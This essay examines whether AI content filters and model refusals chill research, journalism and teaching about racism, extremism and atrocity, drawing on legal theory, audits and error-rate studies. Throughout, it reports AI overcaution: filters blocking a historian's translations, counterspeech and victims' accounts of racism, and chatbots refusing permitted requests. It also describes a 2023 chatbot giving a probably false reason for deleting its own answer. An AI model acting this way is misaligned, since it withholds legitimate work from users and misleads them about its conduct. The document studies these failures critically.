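# Do AI content filters deter research, journalism and teaching about prejudice?

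## What is a chilling effect, and how can an AI filter cause one?

The historian Merve Tekgürler reported in *LLMs for Translation* (2025) that a safety filter stopped Google's AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro from translating 174 of 755 sentences in an eighteenth-century memoir by an Ottoman prisoner of war.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and translate, summarise or classify text that a user supplies. Their makers try to keep them from producing hate speech, extremist material and graphic violence. They train the underlying language model to refuse certain requests, and they use content filters, which are separate classifiers that score a prompt or an answer and block it when the score passes a threshold. Historians, social scientists, journalists and teachers who work on racism, extremism or atrocity have to handle the same kinds of text, so they can run into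 the same restrictions.

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful, legitimate activity, or make it more conventional, because they expect trouble or are unsure what the rules allow. Gemini's filter obstructed a task Tekgürler had attempted, but it did not deter Tekgürler, who sent the failed sentences through a second time, ran the same test on a German translation, tried other models and published the results. It would have a chilling effect if another historian heard about the episode and chose a blander manuscript as a result.

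Obstruction leaves a record that researchers can count, but deterrence is harder to identify because work that was never done may have been prevented by something else, such as a lack of money or interest. Either can occur without the other. Google now leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to its developer guide, *Safety settings*. A historian who gave up on Gemini because of the older model's record may be avoiding a barrier that Google has since lowered.

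### Deterrence and conformity

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American law. The legal scholar Paul Freund used it in a 1951 article, and over the next two decades the US Supreme Court invoked the idea against anti-communist statutes and other laws that touched on speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), Justice William Brennan objected to an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. He worried that people would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than the law required, withholding even true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

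The legal theorist Frederick Schauer turned this worry into a theory in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He wrote, "The very essence of a chilling effect is an act of deterrence." Schauer reasoned that because rules are imprecise and courts make mistakes, someone who knows that a statement is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will find otherwise, and for the cost of a defence even if it does not. A rational speaker weighs the probability of wrongful punishment, multiplied by its severity, against the value of speaking, and stays silent when the risk is greater. Schauer had in mind fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of government benefits. The theory covers only lawful conduct, because a rule that discourages unlawful conduct is working as intended. Similarly, a filter that deters someone who wants new propaganda is not chilling anything legitimate.

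If people reason as Schauer supposed, the chilling effect of an AI filter depends largely on the size of the penalty. A researcher loses a minute when a question is refused, but could lose months of saved work and a tool that the rest of the project depends on if the account is suspended. A refusal alone should therefore deter few people, and a threat to the account should deter many more.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney draws on psychology and criminology to argue that people seldom make the calculation Schauer describes, often do not know what the law says, and respond weakly to legal threats. One review that Penney cites put the effects of deterrence at "modest to negligible". However, much of that research is about crime. A historian deciding whether to risk a work account may well calculate more carefully than the offenders in those studies,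 so the evidence weakens Schauer's account less for cautious professionals than for the general public.

Penney proposes conformity instead. People who are unsure how to act look for the norm and follow it. In the classic demonstration, from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, and its apparent movement was an optical illusion. People judging alone gave widely differing answers. In groups of three, speaking aloud, they converged on a common figure, and they kept to it when they later judged alone. Penney holds that a vague law or possible surveillance affects people in a similar way. Some fall silent, but the larger effect is that people shift what they say and do towards whatever seems normal and acceptable. The experiment is better evidence for this mechanism than for its strength outside the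 laboratory, for example when a teacher plans a syllabus on lynching.

Penney also predicts that the more individual and personal a threat is, the larger its chilling effect. An ordinary statute would rank near the bottom. Penney has since expanded the theory into a book, *Chilling Effects* (2025). According to the legal researcher Te-Ying Chen in *Book review* (2026), the book traces chilling to observation, uncertainty, personalisation and power. An AI company can expose a user to all four. It monitors use, may not explain a block, can address a warning to one account holder, and can close the account.

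Both theories therefore predict that account warnings should have a stronger chilling effect than anything else an AI service does. They disagree about ordinary refusals that carry no penalty. Schauer's theory implies that these should hardly matter, while Penney's implies that they could, because a message that a request breaks a policy gives an uncertain user a norm to follow. A teacher who receives one might replace a Nazi children's book with a textbook paragraph about it, even without fearing punishment. A search for abandoned projects would miss this change, because the teacher still taught the lesson.

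Neither theory makes an AI filter a constitutional matter. Youn (2013) explains in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action* that, in legal usage, the term refers to government action that indirectly deters a speaker, whereas AI companies are private. The claim that their filters deter people is about behaviour, so it has to be tested against evidence of what people do.

### Where an AI service can intervene

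The earliest point at which filtering can happen is the model's training. Developers teach the model to decline some requests and to handle sensitive subjects with care. A refusal appears as a reply in the conversation, and may include a reason or an offer of something milder. If the provider's own rules allow the request, this is a false refusal, but the user can at least see it and then rephrase the request or explain its purpose.

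A filter on the prompt acts before the model answers. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, when a prompt is blocked on Google's service for business customers, the software that sent it receives a code instead of an answer. One code means prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material, and another means only that the reason is unspecified. On the developer service, the request fails with an error, and Google's sample message ends with "Please modify your input and retry." Someone writing their own question can follow this advice, which pushes them slightly towards conventional wording, but someone translating a historical document can't change the input without falsifying the source.

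AI filters block content based on scores. Google scores content in four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Each category gets one score for the probability of harm and one for its severity, both between 0 and 1, and Google sorts the scores into four levels from negligible to high. The customer picks the level at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more legitimate text. The filter blocked one prompt for which Tekgürler recorded a probability of 0.77 and a severity of 0.82 in the sexually explicit category. Probability scores of about 0.45 for hate speech and for harassment did not trigger a block. The scores don't reflect who is asking or why, which is one reason classifiers mislabel the study of prejudice as prejudice.

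Output filters act on what the model has begun to write. The model stops, and Google's system clears the text of the reply, so a program that prints it shows only the word "None". Users of Anthropic's assistant Claude may instead see an error, which Anthropic gives as "Output blocked by content filtering policy". A person in a chat window will notice either, but a scholar who has sent thousands of documents through a script may find only empty cells in a spreadsheet, unless the script also saves the reason for each stop. Tekgürler had changed Google's sample code to save the safety ratings, but one sentence of the German translation still came back empty on both attempts with no safety flag. Of the 208 Ottoman sentences that failed at first, 34 went through when Tekgürler sent the same prompt again. Users cannot easily learn the rules of a system that behaves like this, and under both theories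 uncertainty produces the chill.

Soft moderation, in which a model answers but more briefly, with more hedging or with added warnings, is harder to notice than a refusal. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) gave six models 17 differently worded prompts about each of 400 books, half of which had been formally challenged in American schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers were refusals, but warning language appeared 8 to 15 percentage points more often in answers about the challenged books. The researchers detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit", so their count includes both needless caution and accurate descriptions of a book's contents. It is even harder for a reader to tell the two apart, because they see only one answer and have no plainer version to compare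 it with.

Anthropic can also change an answer without any visible sign. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering," in which the system adds instructions to the hidden text that guides the model when a classifier suspects misuse. Its example is a user who may be trying to produce spam or malware, and Anthropic does not say whether it also steers answers about extremism or hate speech. Nor does it mention notifying the user, who would see an ordinary, perhaps guarded, reply. Steering cannot deter people who are unaware of it, but it can still distort their work.

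Action against the account comes last. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies, and acknowledges that its detection both flags harmless content and misses harmful content. The same prompt could succeed for one user and fail for a colleague. A scholar of hate speech whose sources repeatedly trigger the detector might end up under the stricter filters, if the company counts those false alarms as violations. Warnings and termination are more severe steps. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* advises users to "avoid prompts that may result in disallowed content". This covers more prompts than those that actually produce disallowed content, and following the advice would come close to the behaviour that worried Brennan.

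Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers bans on all grounds, including opening an account from an unsupported location, which Anthropic lists in *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It does not show how many researchers or journalists were banned, and the number could be very small. But deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, and scholars have little information for estimating their risk of being banned.

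### From a blocked request to lost knowledge

The argument that AI filters chill the study of prejudice joins four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Filters block or spoil legitimate work. To show this, someone has to run real research, reporting or teaching material through the tools and count the failures against the number of attempts. Someone must also check that the provider's rules allow the requests, since a block on a forbidden request is no error. Matched neutral text helps to separate a reaction to the subject from ordinary malfunction.

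2. Users notice, and come to expect it. Here the evidence has to come from people, through surveys, interviews or records of what they do after a refusal. Test results cannot supply it. A filter may fail often without anyone noticing, as with the empty spreadsheet cells, and a rumour may spread about a filter that rarely fails.

3. They change what they attempt. This needs a comparison with what the same people would otherwise have done: an experiment that assigns some of them a stricter tool, or a before-and-after study with unaffected subjects as a control. Penney's earlier study of Wikipedia use after revelations of government surveillance is of the before-and-after type. Researchers also have to look at content as well as quantity, because on the conformity theory the number of projects could hold steady while the projects grow tamer. A historian who switches to another tool, or translates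 by hand, has lost time and has not been chilled.

4. Knowledge or public understanding suffers. The evidence would be gaps in the published record, poorer teaching, or stories that nobody reported, together with some reason to think that other people did not fill the gap.

Changed behaviour is the hardest part to prove, and courts have struggled with this for decades. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how inconsistent the Supreme Court has been. In *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about army surveillance of protest groups, the Court held that a "subjective" chill was not enough to bring a lawsuit. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their donors to the state, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the plaintiffs did not have to show any actual burden. A court may have good reason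 to act on a mere risk, since the speech is already lost by the time there is proof. But an empirical claim that AI filters are deterring scholars needs evidence of actual deterrence, and people's own statements that they hold back are not enough on their own.

A filter can also distort research without deterring anyone. Suppose it drops the most violent testimony from a collection and the researcher analyses what is left. This creates non-random missing data, meaning that some kinds of item are more likely to be missing than others. These gaps bias the findings, making the published history milder than the sources.

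## Why do filters mistake the study of prejudice for prejudice?

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who uses a hateful sentence expresses hatred with it, while someone who mentions it quotes or describes it. Take the sentence "Those people are vermin, and we should drive them out." A man who posts it under a photograph of his new neighbours is using it. A reporter who writes that a councillor said it at a public meeting is mentioning it, as are a survivor who recounts a crowd shouting it at her parents and a teacher who reads it to a class and asks why a propagandist would compare people to animals.

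The sentence is the same in all four settings, so a filter that reacts to its words will give them similar scores. Only the surrounding text differs, such as "the councillor said", and sometimes there is none. A historian who pastes a racist pamphlet into a translation tool sends exactly what the pamphleteer wrote. The request for a translation makes this a mention, but a classifier that scores only the pasted passage doesn't take that request into account. The sentences that Gemini's filter blocked in the Ottoman memoir also reached it as raw source text.

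Filters make this mistake partly because of the examples their classifiers learn from. Developers often collect these examples by searching for keywords that tend to occur in abuse, then pay people to label them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a typical instruction, which asks whether a text contains rude, hateful or disrespectful language. A news report that quotes a hateful remark does contain hateful language, so an annotator who answers accurately will give the report and the remark the same label. A classifier trained on those labels will learn to treat them the same way.

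### How often models confuse the two

Gligorić and colleagues measured this confusion using existing collections of harmful statements paired with counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims. One pair contains the claim that Jews are greedy by birth and a reply that traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the statement and the reply averaged between three and four words.

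The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for uses. The researchers then tested whether the models and several dedicated classifiers would label each text as hate speech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.89% of the replies, and Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, wrongly flagged 20%. The two kinds of error tended to occur together. Across replies to both hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of those it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.54% of those it had classified correctly.

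The hate speech test was small. GPT-4's 8.89% is eight replies out of 90, with a margin of error from about 4% to 14%. GPT-4 also flagged a larger share of replies with quotation marks (two of seven) than without (six of 83), though this result rests on even fewer cases. The same pattern appeared in replies to misinformation, where it flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and about 10% of those without. One explanation is that people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language. If the pattern holds more widely, filters would be more likely to flag historians and reporters, who are supposed to quote exactly.

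The error rate also varied with the target of the hatred. GPT-4 flagged about 12% of replies to hatred of Jews and 9% of replies to hatred of people of colour, but under 1% of replies to hatred of migrants.

Confusing mention with use does not explain every flag on counterspeech. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports high toxicity scores for replies to hate speech. To check whether quotations were the cause, its researchers deleted quoted passages, replaced common slurs with "person", and scored the replies again. The average scores barely changed. It seems that people seldom quote the abuse they are answering in online arguments, and that something else in the replies accounts for the scores. Archives and lesson materials are different because quotations may make up most of their text.

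### Whether teaching the distinction helps

Gligorić and colleagues also tried to correct the mistake. They gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, showed it worked examples, and asked it to reason step by step before answering. Wrongful flags on replies to hate speech fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while detection of real hate speech fell slightly, from 80% to 77.6%. The definition and instruction alone reduced wrongful flags to 5.41%, and examples alone reduced them to 5.02%. The drop is good evidence that confusing use with mention causes many of the wrongful flags. The researchers acknowledge the risk that people could learn to disguise abuse as counterspeech.

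Newer models may need less training to tell an insult from a condemnation of it. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote paired sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. In their clearest test, both sentences in a pair contain the same slur against a woman, but one uses it as an insult and the other condemns it. The best of five simple classifiers labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of pairs, and a frontier language model did so in every pair. The simple classifier passed all 72 condemnations but also passed 14 of the 72 insults, so it blocked too little rather than too much.

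However, the perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because in the paper's own translation, one sentence labelled as misogynistic reads "She was called", followed by the slur. A witness or a reporter would describe an insult in the same words. A model that matches this label would flag testimony as well as abuse.

Slurs that a community has reclaimed are even harder for filters to classify. They are used rather than mentioned, but scholars of slang or music encounter them constantly. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. When Chance and Chang added definitions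 of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

Gligorić and colleagues had more success, but on a different task. The wording of a reply to hate speech usually makes its purpose clear. Whether a slur is friendly or hostile can depend on who is speaking, which the post may not reveal and no definition can supply. Chance and Chang also found that they could steer only systems that take their policy as part of the prompt. Someone using a commercial assistant can explain a project in the prompt, but normally cannot rewrite the policy that the provider gave its filter.

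A model may not follow even an explicit policy. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), researchers told models which criterion to apply, and some still blocked harmless text, as well as requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures. The paper concedes that blocking those requests would be reasonable on many real services, but it was not what the criterion called for.

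### When single words decide

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report the broadest test of commercial filters. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used four collections of labelled English text, each half hateful and half not. The table gives their results for two of these, one of long online comments with open hostility and one of sentences, many of them machine-written, that express prejudice indirectly.

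| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Harmless sentences flagged (indirect set) | Hateful sentences missed (indirect set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service blocked harmless text and let hateful text through. Hartmann and colleagues trace both failures to the services' reliance on words that name groups. The services flag a neutral sentence about Jews or gay people because it contains such a word. They can miss a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin because it names no group and uses no slur.

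They tested this by replacing the name of a minority with that of a majority group in tens of thousands of sentences and comparing the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 over its counterpart. The effect was small for many other groups, and words for Latinos often lowered the score. In one of the four collections, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral word for a minority were labeled as hate. This suggests how the bias could arise, since a classifier that learned from similar data could do well in training by treating the word itself as evidence of hate.

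Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 harmless sentences that the services had flagged. Descriptive statements, which scholarship relies on, made up 35% of Google's errors in the sample and between 9% and 16% of the other services' errors. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors. Google's service was the extreme case in other respects too. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews, half of which were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

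Similar errors have persisted. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that, among AI-written sentences about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Developers have known about the general problem for years. Researchers at the University of Washington's Allen School (2019) found that, in one dataset, a toxicity tool flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in general American English. Anyone who filters oral histories with such a tool could lose more of some speakers' testimony because of their dialect.

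Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, found that AI systems can score the same slurs very differently. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with set phrases, and had seven systems score them. Most of the sentences were hateful, but some were neutral or positive, and some of the positive ones named the group with a slur, as in "All … are great people". Averaged across the systems, positive sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur scored 0.616 out of 1, and those with antisemitic slurs scored 0.526. For racial slurs against Black people, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142.

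The high scores may not be mistakes. Fasching and Lelkes class these sentences as implicit hate speech, and praising people while calling them by a slur is different from quoting the slur. The test is better evidence of how heavily each system weighs a single word than of how often it would block a scholar. Another result is more relevant to historians of extremism. A moderation service from the French company Mistral scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's service relies largely on the group's name. Praise for the Klan may deserve a high score, but a filter that relies on the name could also give a high score to a dry account of the Klan's membership.

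Most of this evidence concerns tools sold for moderating posts. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) explains that developers also use such classifiers as output filters, so the evidence is relevant to AI assistants. An earlier audit of OpenAI's system found that it flagged many summaries of television episodes, including some from shows rated PG. However, the systems in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and Chance and Chang note that Perspective is being retired as platforms turn to language models.

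Filters applied at different stages often classify the same passage differently. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters used to screen training text with the guardrails that other developers place around finished models. Three of the four agreed only weakly with every guardrail, so a passage can pass one check and fail another without the user being able to find out why. The paper also cites earlier work showing that blocklists removed benign mentions of identity terms and material by sex educators.

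### Accounts of experienced racism

A person who describes a racist incident often has to repeat what the other person said. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, 2023) calls the original remark an "act" and the later account a "recall". A filter that cannot tell the two apart may block a victim's account because it repeats the offensive remark.

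In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) ran real posts from a social media platform for neighbourhoods through five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models. All five disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, and so did human users.

The human result complicates the explanation. A reader can understand that a neighbour is recounting an insult and still want the post gone, perhaps because it is upsetting or seems to accuse the neighbourhood. Better reading comprehension would not fix that, and a model trained on people's flags could learn to flag the same posts. Lee and colleagues therefore reframed the community guidelines that people see, and users across the political spectrum silenced such posts less. This worked on human judgement, and applying it to a classifier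 would need a separate test.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing the chilling effect. Black Americans who only saw such a post being suppressed had a worse view of the community and of their own place in it. People who feel unwelcome may well post less, but the experiment measured how participants felt about the community, not whether they withheld anything.

Annotators also disagree about what hate speech is, which limits how accurate any classifier can be. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes early work in which toxicity models scored 0.95 on a standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their scores fell to 0.73 at best once researchers took this disagreement into account.

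### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When malicious requests are rare, a filter can classify most text correctly and still be wrong about most of what it blocks. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an AI service receives 100,000 requests that mention hateful material, and 1% are malicious. Its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The filter will then block 900 of the 1,000 malicious requests and 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate ones, so about 85% of its blocks will be mistakes.

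In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then

share of blocks that are mistakes = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

The threshold sets both *t* and *f*, while *p* depends on who uses the service. The next table uses invented figures to show the effect of changing first the threshold and then the users.

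| Case | Malicious share | Malicious caught | Legitimate wrongly blocked | Malicious blocks | Mistaken blocks | Mistakes as share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| Lower threshold | 1% | 97% | 15% | 970 | 14,850 | 94% |
| Higher threshold | 1% | 70% | 1% | 700 | 990 | 59% |
| Fewer malicious users | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 98% |
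| More malicious users | 10% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| Half malicious | 50% | 90% | 5% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold blocks another 70 malicious requests and another 9,900 legitimate ones, or about 141 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Raising it lets through 200 more malicious requests and 3,960 more legitimate ones. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a malicious request can do, which these figures don't measure. In the starting case, the filter would have to block fewer than about 0.9% of legitimate requests, while still catching 90% of malicious ones, for most blocked requests to be malicious.

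The last row shows why test results can mislead. Hartmann and colleagues used collections that were half hateful, which is sensible for comparing services. On such a collection, only one in twenty of the invented filter's blocks would be a mistake. On a service for historians where one request in a thousand was malicious, 98% of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes.

The invented error rates are realistic, and perhaps generous to the filters. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter whose versions blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless real-world queries on average, but most of those queries presumably had nothing to do with hatred. On test prompts designed to expose over-blocking, the best version blocked 6.1%, and two rival filters blocked 17% and 22%. Historians' requests are probably more like those test prompts than like everyday questions.

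The assumption that the filter catches 90% is more doubtful. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared filters with each threshold set to flag no more than 5% of safe items. The best filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests of all kinds, and the next best caught 66.1%. At those rates instead of 90%, mistakes would make up 86% and 88% of blocks in the starting case.

Teaching GPT-4 the use–mention distinction helps more than any change of threshold in the table, because it reduces wrongful blocks while barely reducing the share of malicious requests blocked. If 1% of requests were malicious, 92% of GPT-4's blocks would be mistakes at its error rates before the teaching. Afterwards, 66% would still be mistakes, even though the model then misclassified fewer than one in sixty harmless texts.

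The threshold is often hard for users to discover. Fasching and Lelkes had to infer from the results that OpenAI's service flags text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.629. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective gave its customers some guidance on choosing a threshold, while the other services left the choice to them. They suspect that poor thresholds caused some of the errors they recorded. At the threshold they used, Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in the indirect set. But it scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences.

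A provider that checks its blocks can see that 85% of them are mistakes, while an individual researcher faces a 5% risk of a wrongful block on each request. Over 50 requests, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 92% if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because they cluster around particular words and groups. A scholar of antisemitism may run into wrongful blocks every day, while a colleague who studies hostility to migrants hardly notices the filter.

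## How often do AI assistants refuse or soften answers on these subjects?

How often AI assistants refuse or soften answers depends mostly on the task. In two large audits from 2025, AI models refused fewer than one in twenty requests to describe a politician or to repeat an encyclopedia article on a social issue. In other tests, they refused to write persuasive posts and protest flyers several times as often. Few of these audits and tests included requests to work with hateful text supplied by the user, which historians of racism often need to make.

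### The first chatbots

In February 2023 a reporter asked Microsoft's new chatbot what the Holocaust was. According to Semafor's *Microsoft’s new AI didn’t want to talk about the Holocaust* (2023), it replied that it did not know how to discuss the topic. In a second window it began an answer, deleted it and refused again. It then said it had removed the text because the subject might be upsetting. Microsoft said a second AI system, which checked everything the chatbot wrote, had deleted the answer, so the chatbot's explanation was probably false. This was one person's experience with a new product, and the chatbot became more forthcoming once the reporter asked it to speak freely.

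Other chatbots of the period could answer the basic question. ADL's *AI Chatbots* describes an early check by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism. Its researchers asked five chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the Holocaust happened and how we can be sure. None denied it. Gemini listed evidence and explained why denial is wrong. Claude gave little detail, but that doesn't prove that a filter or safety rule shortened its answer.

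In a broader comparison for the technology site Gizmodo, *We Tested AI Censorship* (2024), Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial questions to each of five chatbots. Gemini refused ten of them, including "Where is Gaza". ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each refused the same three, about pornography sites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Grok refused none. All five answered a question about racism in American police forces, but each replied with some version of "it's complex" and offered arguments for both sides. Google was then being criticized for historically false pictures from its image generator, and Zeff and Germain expected Gemini's extra caution to be temporary.

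The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found a much higher refusal rate. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) gave 28 prompts to each of five chatbots, which refused 41% of the 140 requests. The prompts concerned views that are lawful but may hurt or offend, such as the claim that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. The refusal rate depended on the type of request. Ten prompts asked what arguments people make for a view, and the chatbots refused 6% of these. The other 18 asked for a Facebook post promoting a view, and the chatbots refused 61% of those. Claude 2 explained the arguments every time but wrote none of the posts.

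They also ran the 28 prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged one, whereas ChatGPT refused eight. This suggests that most of its refusals came from the model's training, not a separate filter.

The researchers counted an answer as acceptable even if it came with warnings or rebuttals. When they asked Inflection's chatbot Pi why some people oppose transgender women competing in women's tournaments, it used 55 words to present the arguments and 92 to rebut them. A stricter count would have produced a higher refusal rate.

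### What changed by 2025

The group repeated its test in early 2025 and found that refusals had fallen to about 25%, according to an account published by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. In a larger version of the test, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave 64 prompts to each of eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered, with the same company's 2024 result where there is one.

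| Company and 2025 model | Arguments, 2024 | Arguments, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2024 | Facebook posts, 2025 | All prompts, 2024 | All prompts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 58% | 36% | 73% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 100% | 33% | 85% | 46% | 91% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 68% | 71% | 80% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | – | 100% | – | 93% | – | 95% |
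| Mistral, Medium 3.1 | – | 100% | – | 93% | – | 95% |
| xAI, Grok 4 | – | 100% | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | – | 79% | – | 80% | – | 80% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | – | 75% | – | 40% | – | 53% |

The average refusal rate across all eight models was about 17%, down from 41%, partly because the 2025 test added some permissive companies. The three companies in both tests give a fairer comparison, and their average fell from 49% to 19%. The researchers had also more than doubled the number of prompts, but the new prompts alone are unlikely to explain a drop that large. Nearly all of the drop came from prompts for Facebook posts, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's refusal rates for arguments were already as low as possible.

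The best evidence on changes over time comes from AI Watchman, a system that sends the same material to AI models every two weeks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Most topics came from the Pew Research Center's list of public issues, and 20 others are heavily censored on the Chinese web. The system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page's text and also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

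Some of these refusals had little to do with the subject. In GPT-4.1's first run, the stated reason for 103 of 166 refusals was the length of the text, so the researchers began shortening long pages and trying again. For other refusals, the stated reason was copyright, although Wikipedia's licence permits copying. The remaining refusal rate still includes some of these cases, so it overstates how often the models refused because of the content.

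GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But Dai and colleagues also found unannounced increases. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. A user who started a project in July could have met new refusals a month later. A single audit can also go out of date within weeks.

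Refusals therefore fell between early 2024 and September 2025, at least for the three companies with results for both years. The decline may not continue in models released in the second half of 2026, which could refuse less because they judge context better, or more because their makers have become more cautious.

### Racism, extremism and atrocity

Most of these averages mix racism with abortion, elections and the origins of Covid-19. The 2024 test by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama is small enough to separate the subjects by hand. Eight of its 18 Facebook prompts concerned race, the power of white Protestants or Europe's colonial past. The five chatbots refused 25 of the 40 requests based on those prompts (63%) and 30 of the 50 on other subjects (60%). They were restrictive about persuasive posts in general, and race made little difference.

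Which side the user took mattered only slightly on these subjects. Two chatbots wrote a post calling for measures against systemic racism, and one wrote a post opposing them. Three wrote posts on both sides of the question about white Protestants. The user's side mattered more on transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, where four chatbots wrote a post defending participation and none would write one opposing it.

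By 2025 the models from American and French companies answered every test request for arguments, including those on systemic racism, reparations and colonialism. A teacher preparing a debate on reparations would have had little trouble getting the case for each side, but more trouble getting sample posts for students to critique, particularly from Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 42% of requests for posts.

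Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, together refused 11 of 48 requests to explain arguments about atrocities. All 11 concerned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. These refusals follow the Chinese government's wishes and do not result from a filter's difficulty in telling use from mention.

AI Watchman reports a case in which the wording of a text seems to have mattered more than its subject. GPT-5 repeated Wikipedia articles on capital punishment in general and in the United States, but refused to repeat one on capital punishment in Indonesia, citing graphic descriptions of violence. Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly for its restrained style. Witness statements and perpetrators' letters are often far more graphic, so the low refusal rates on Wikipedia pages are closer to a minimum for historical work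 than to an estimate of the actual rate.

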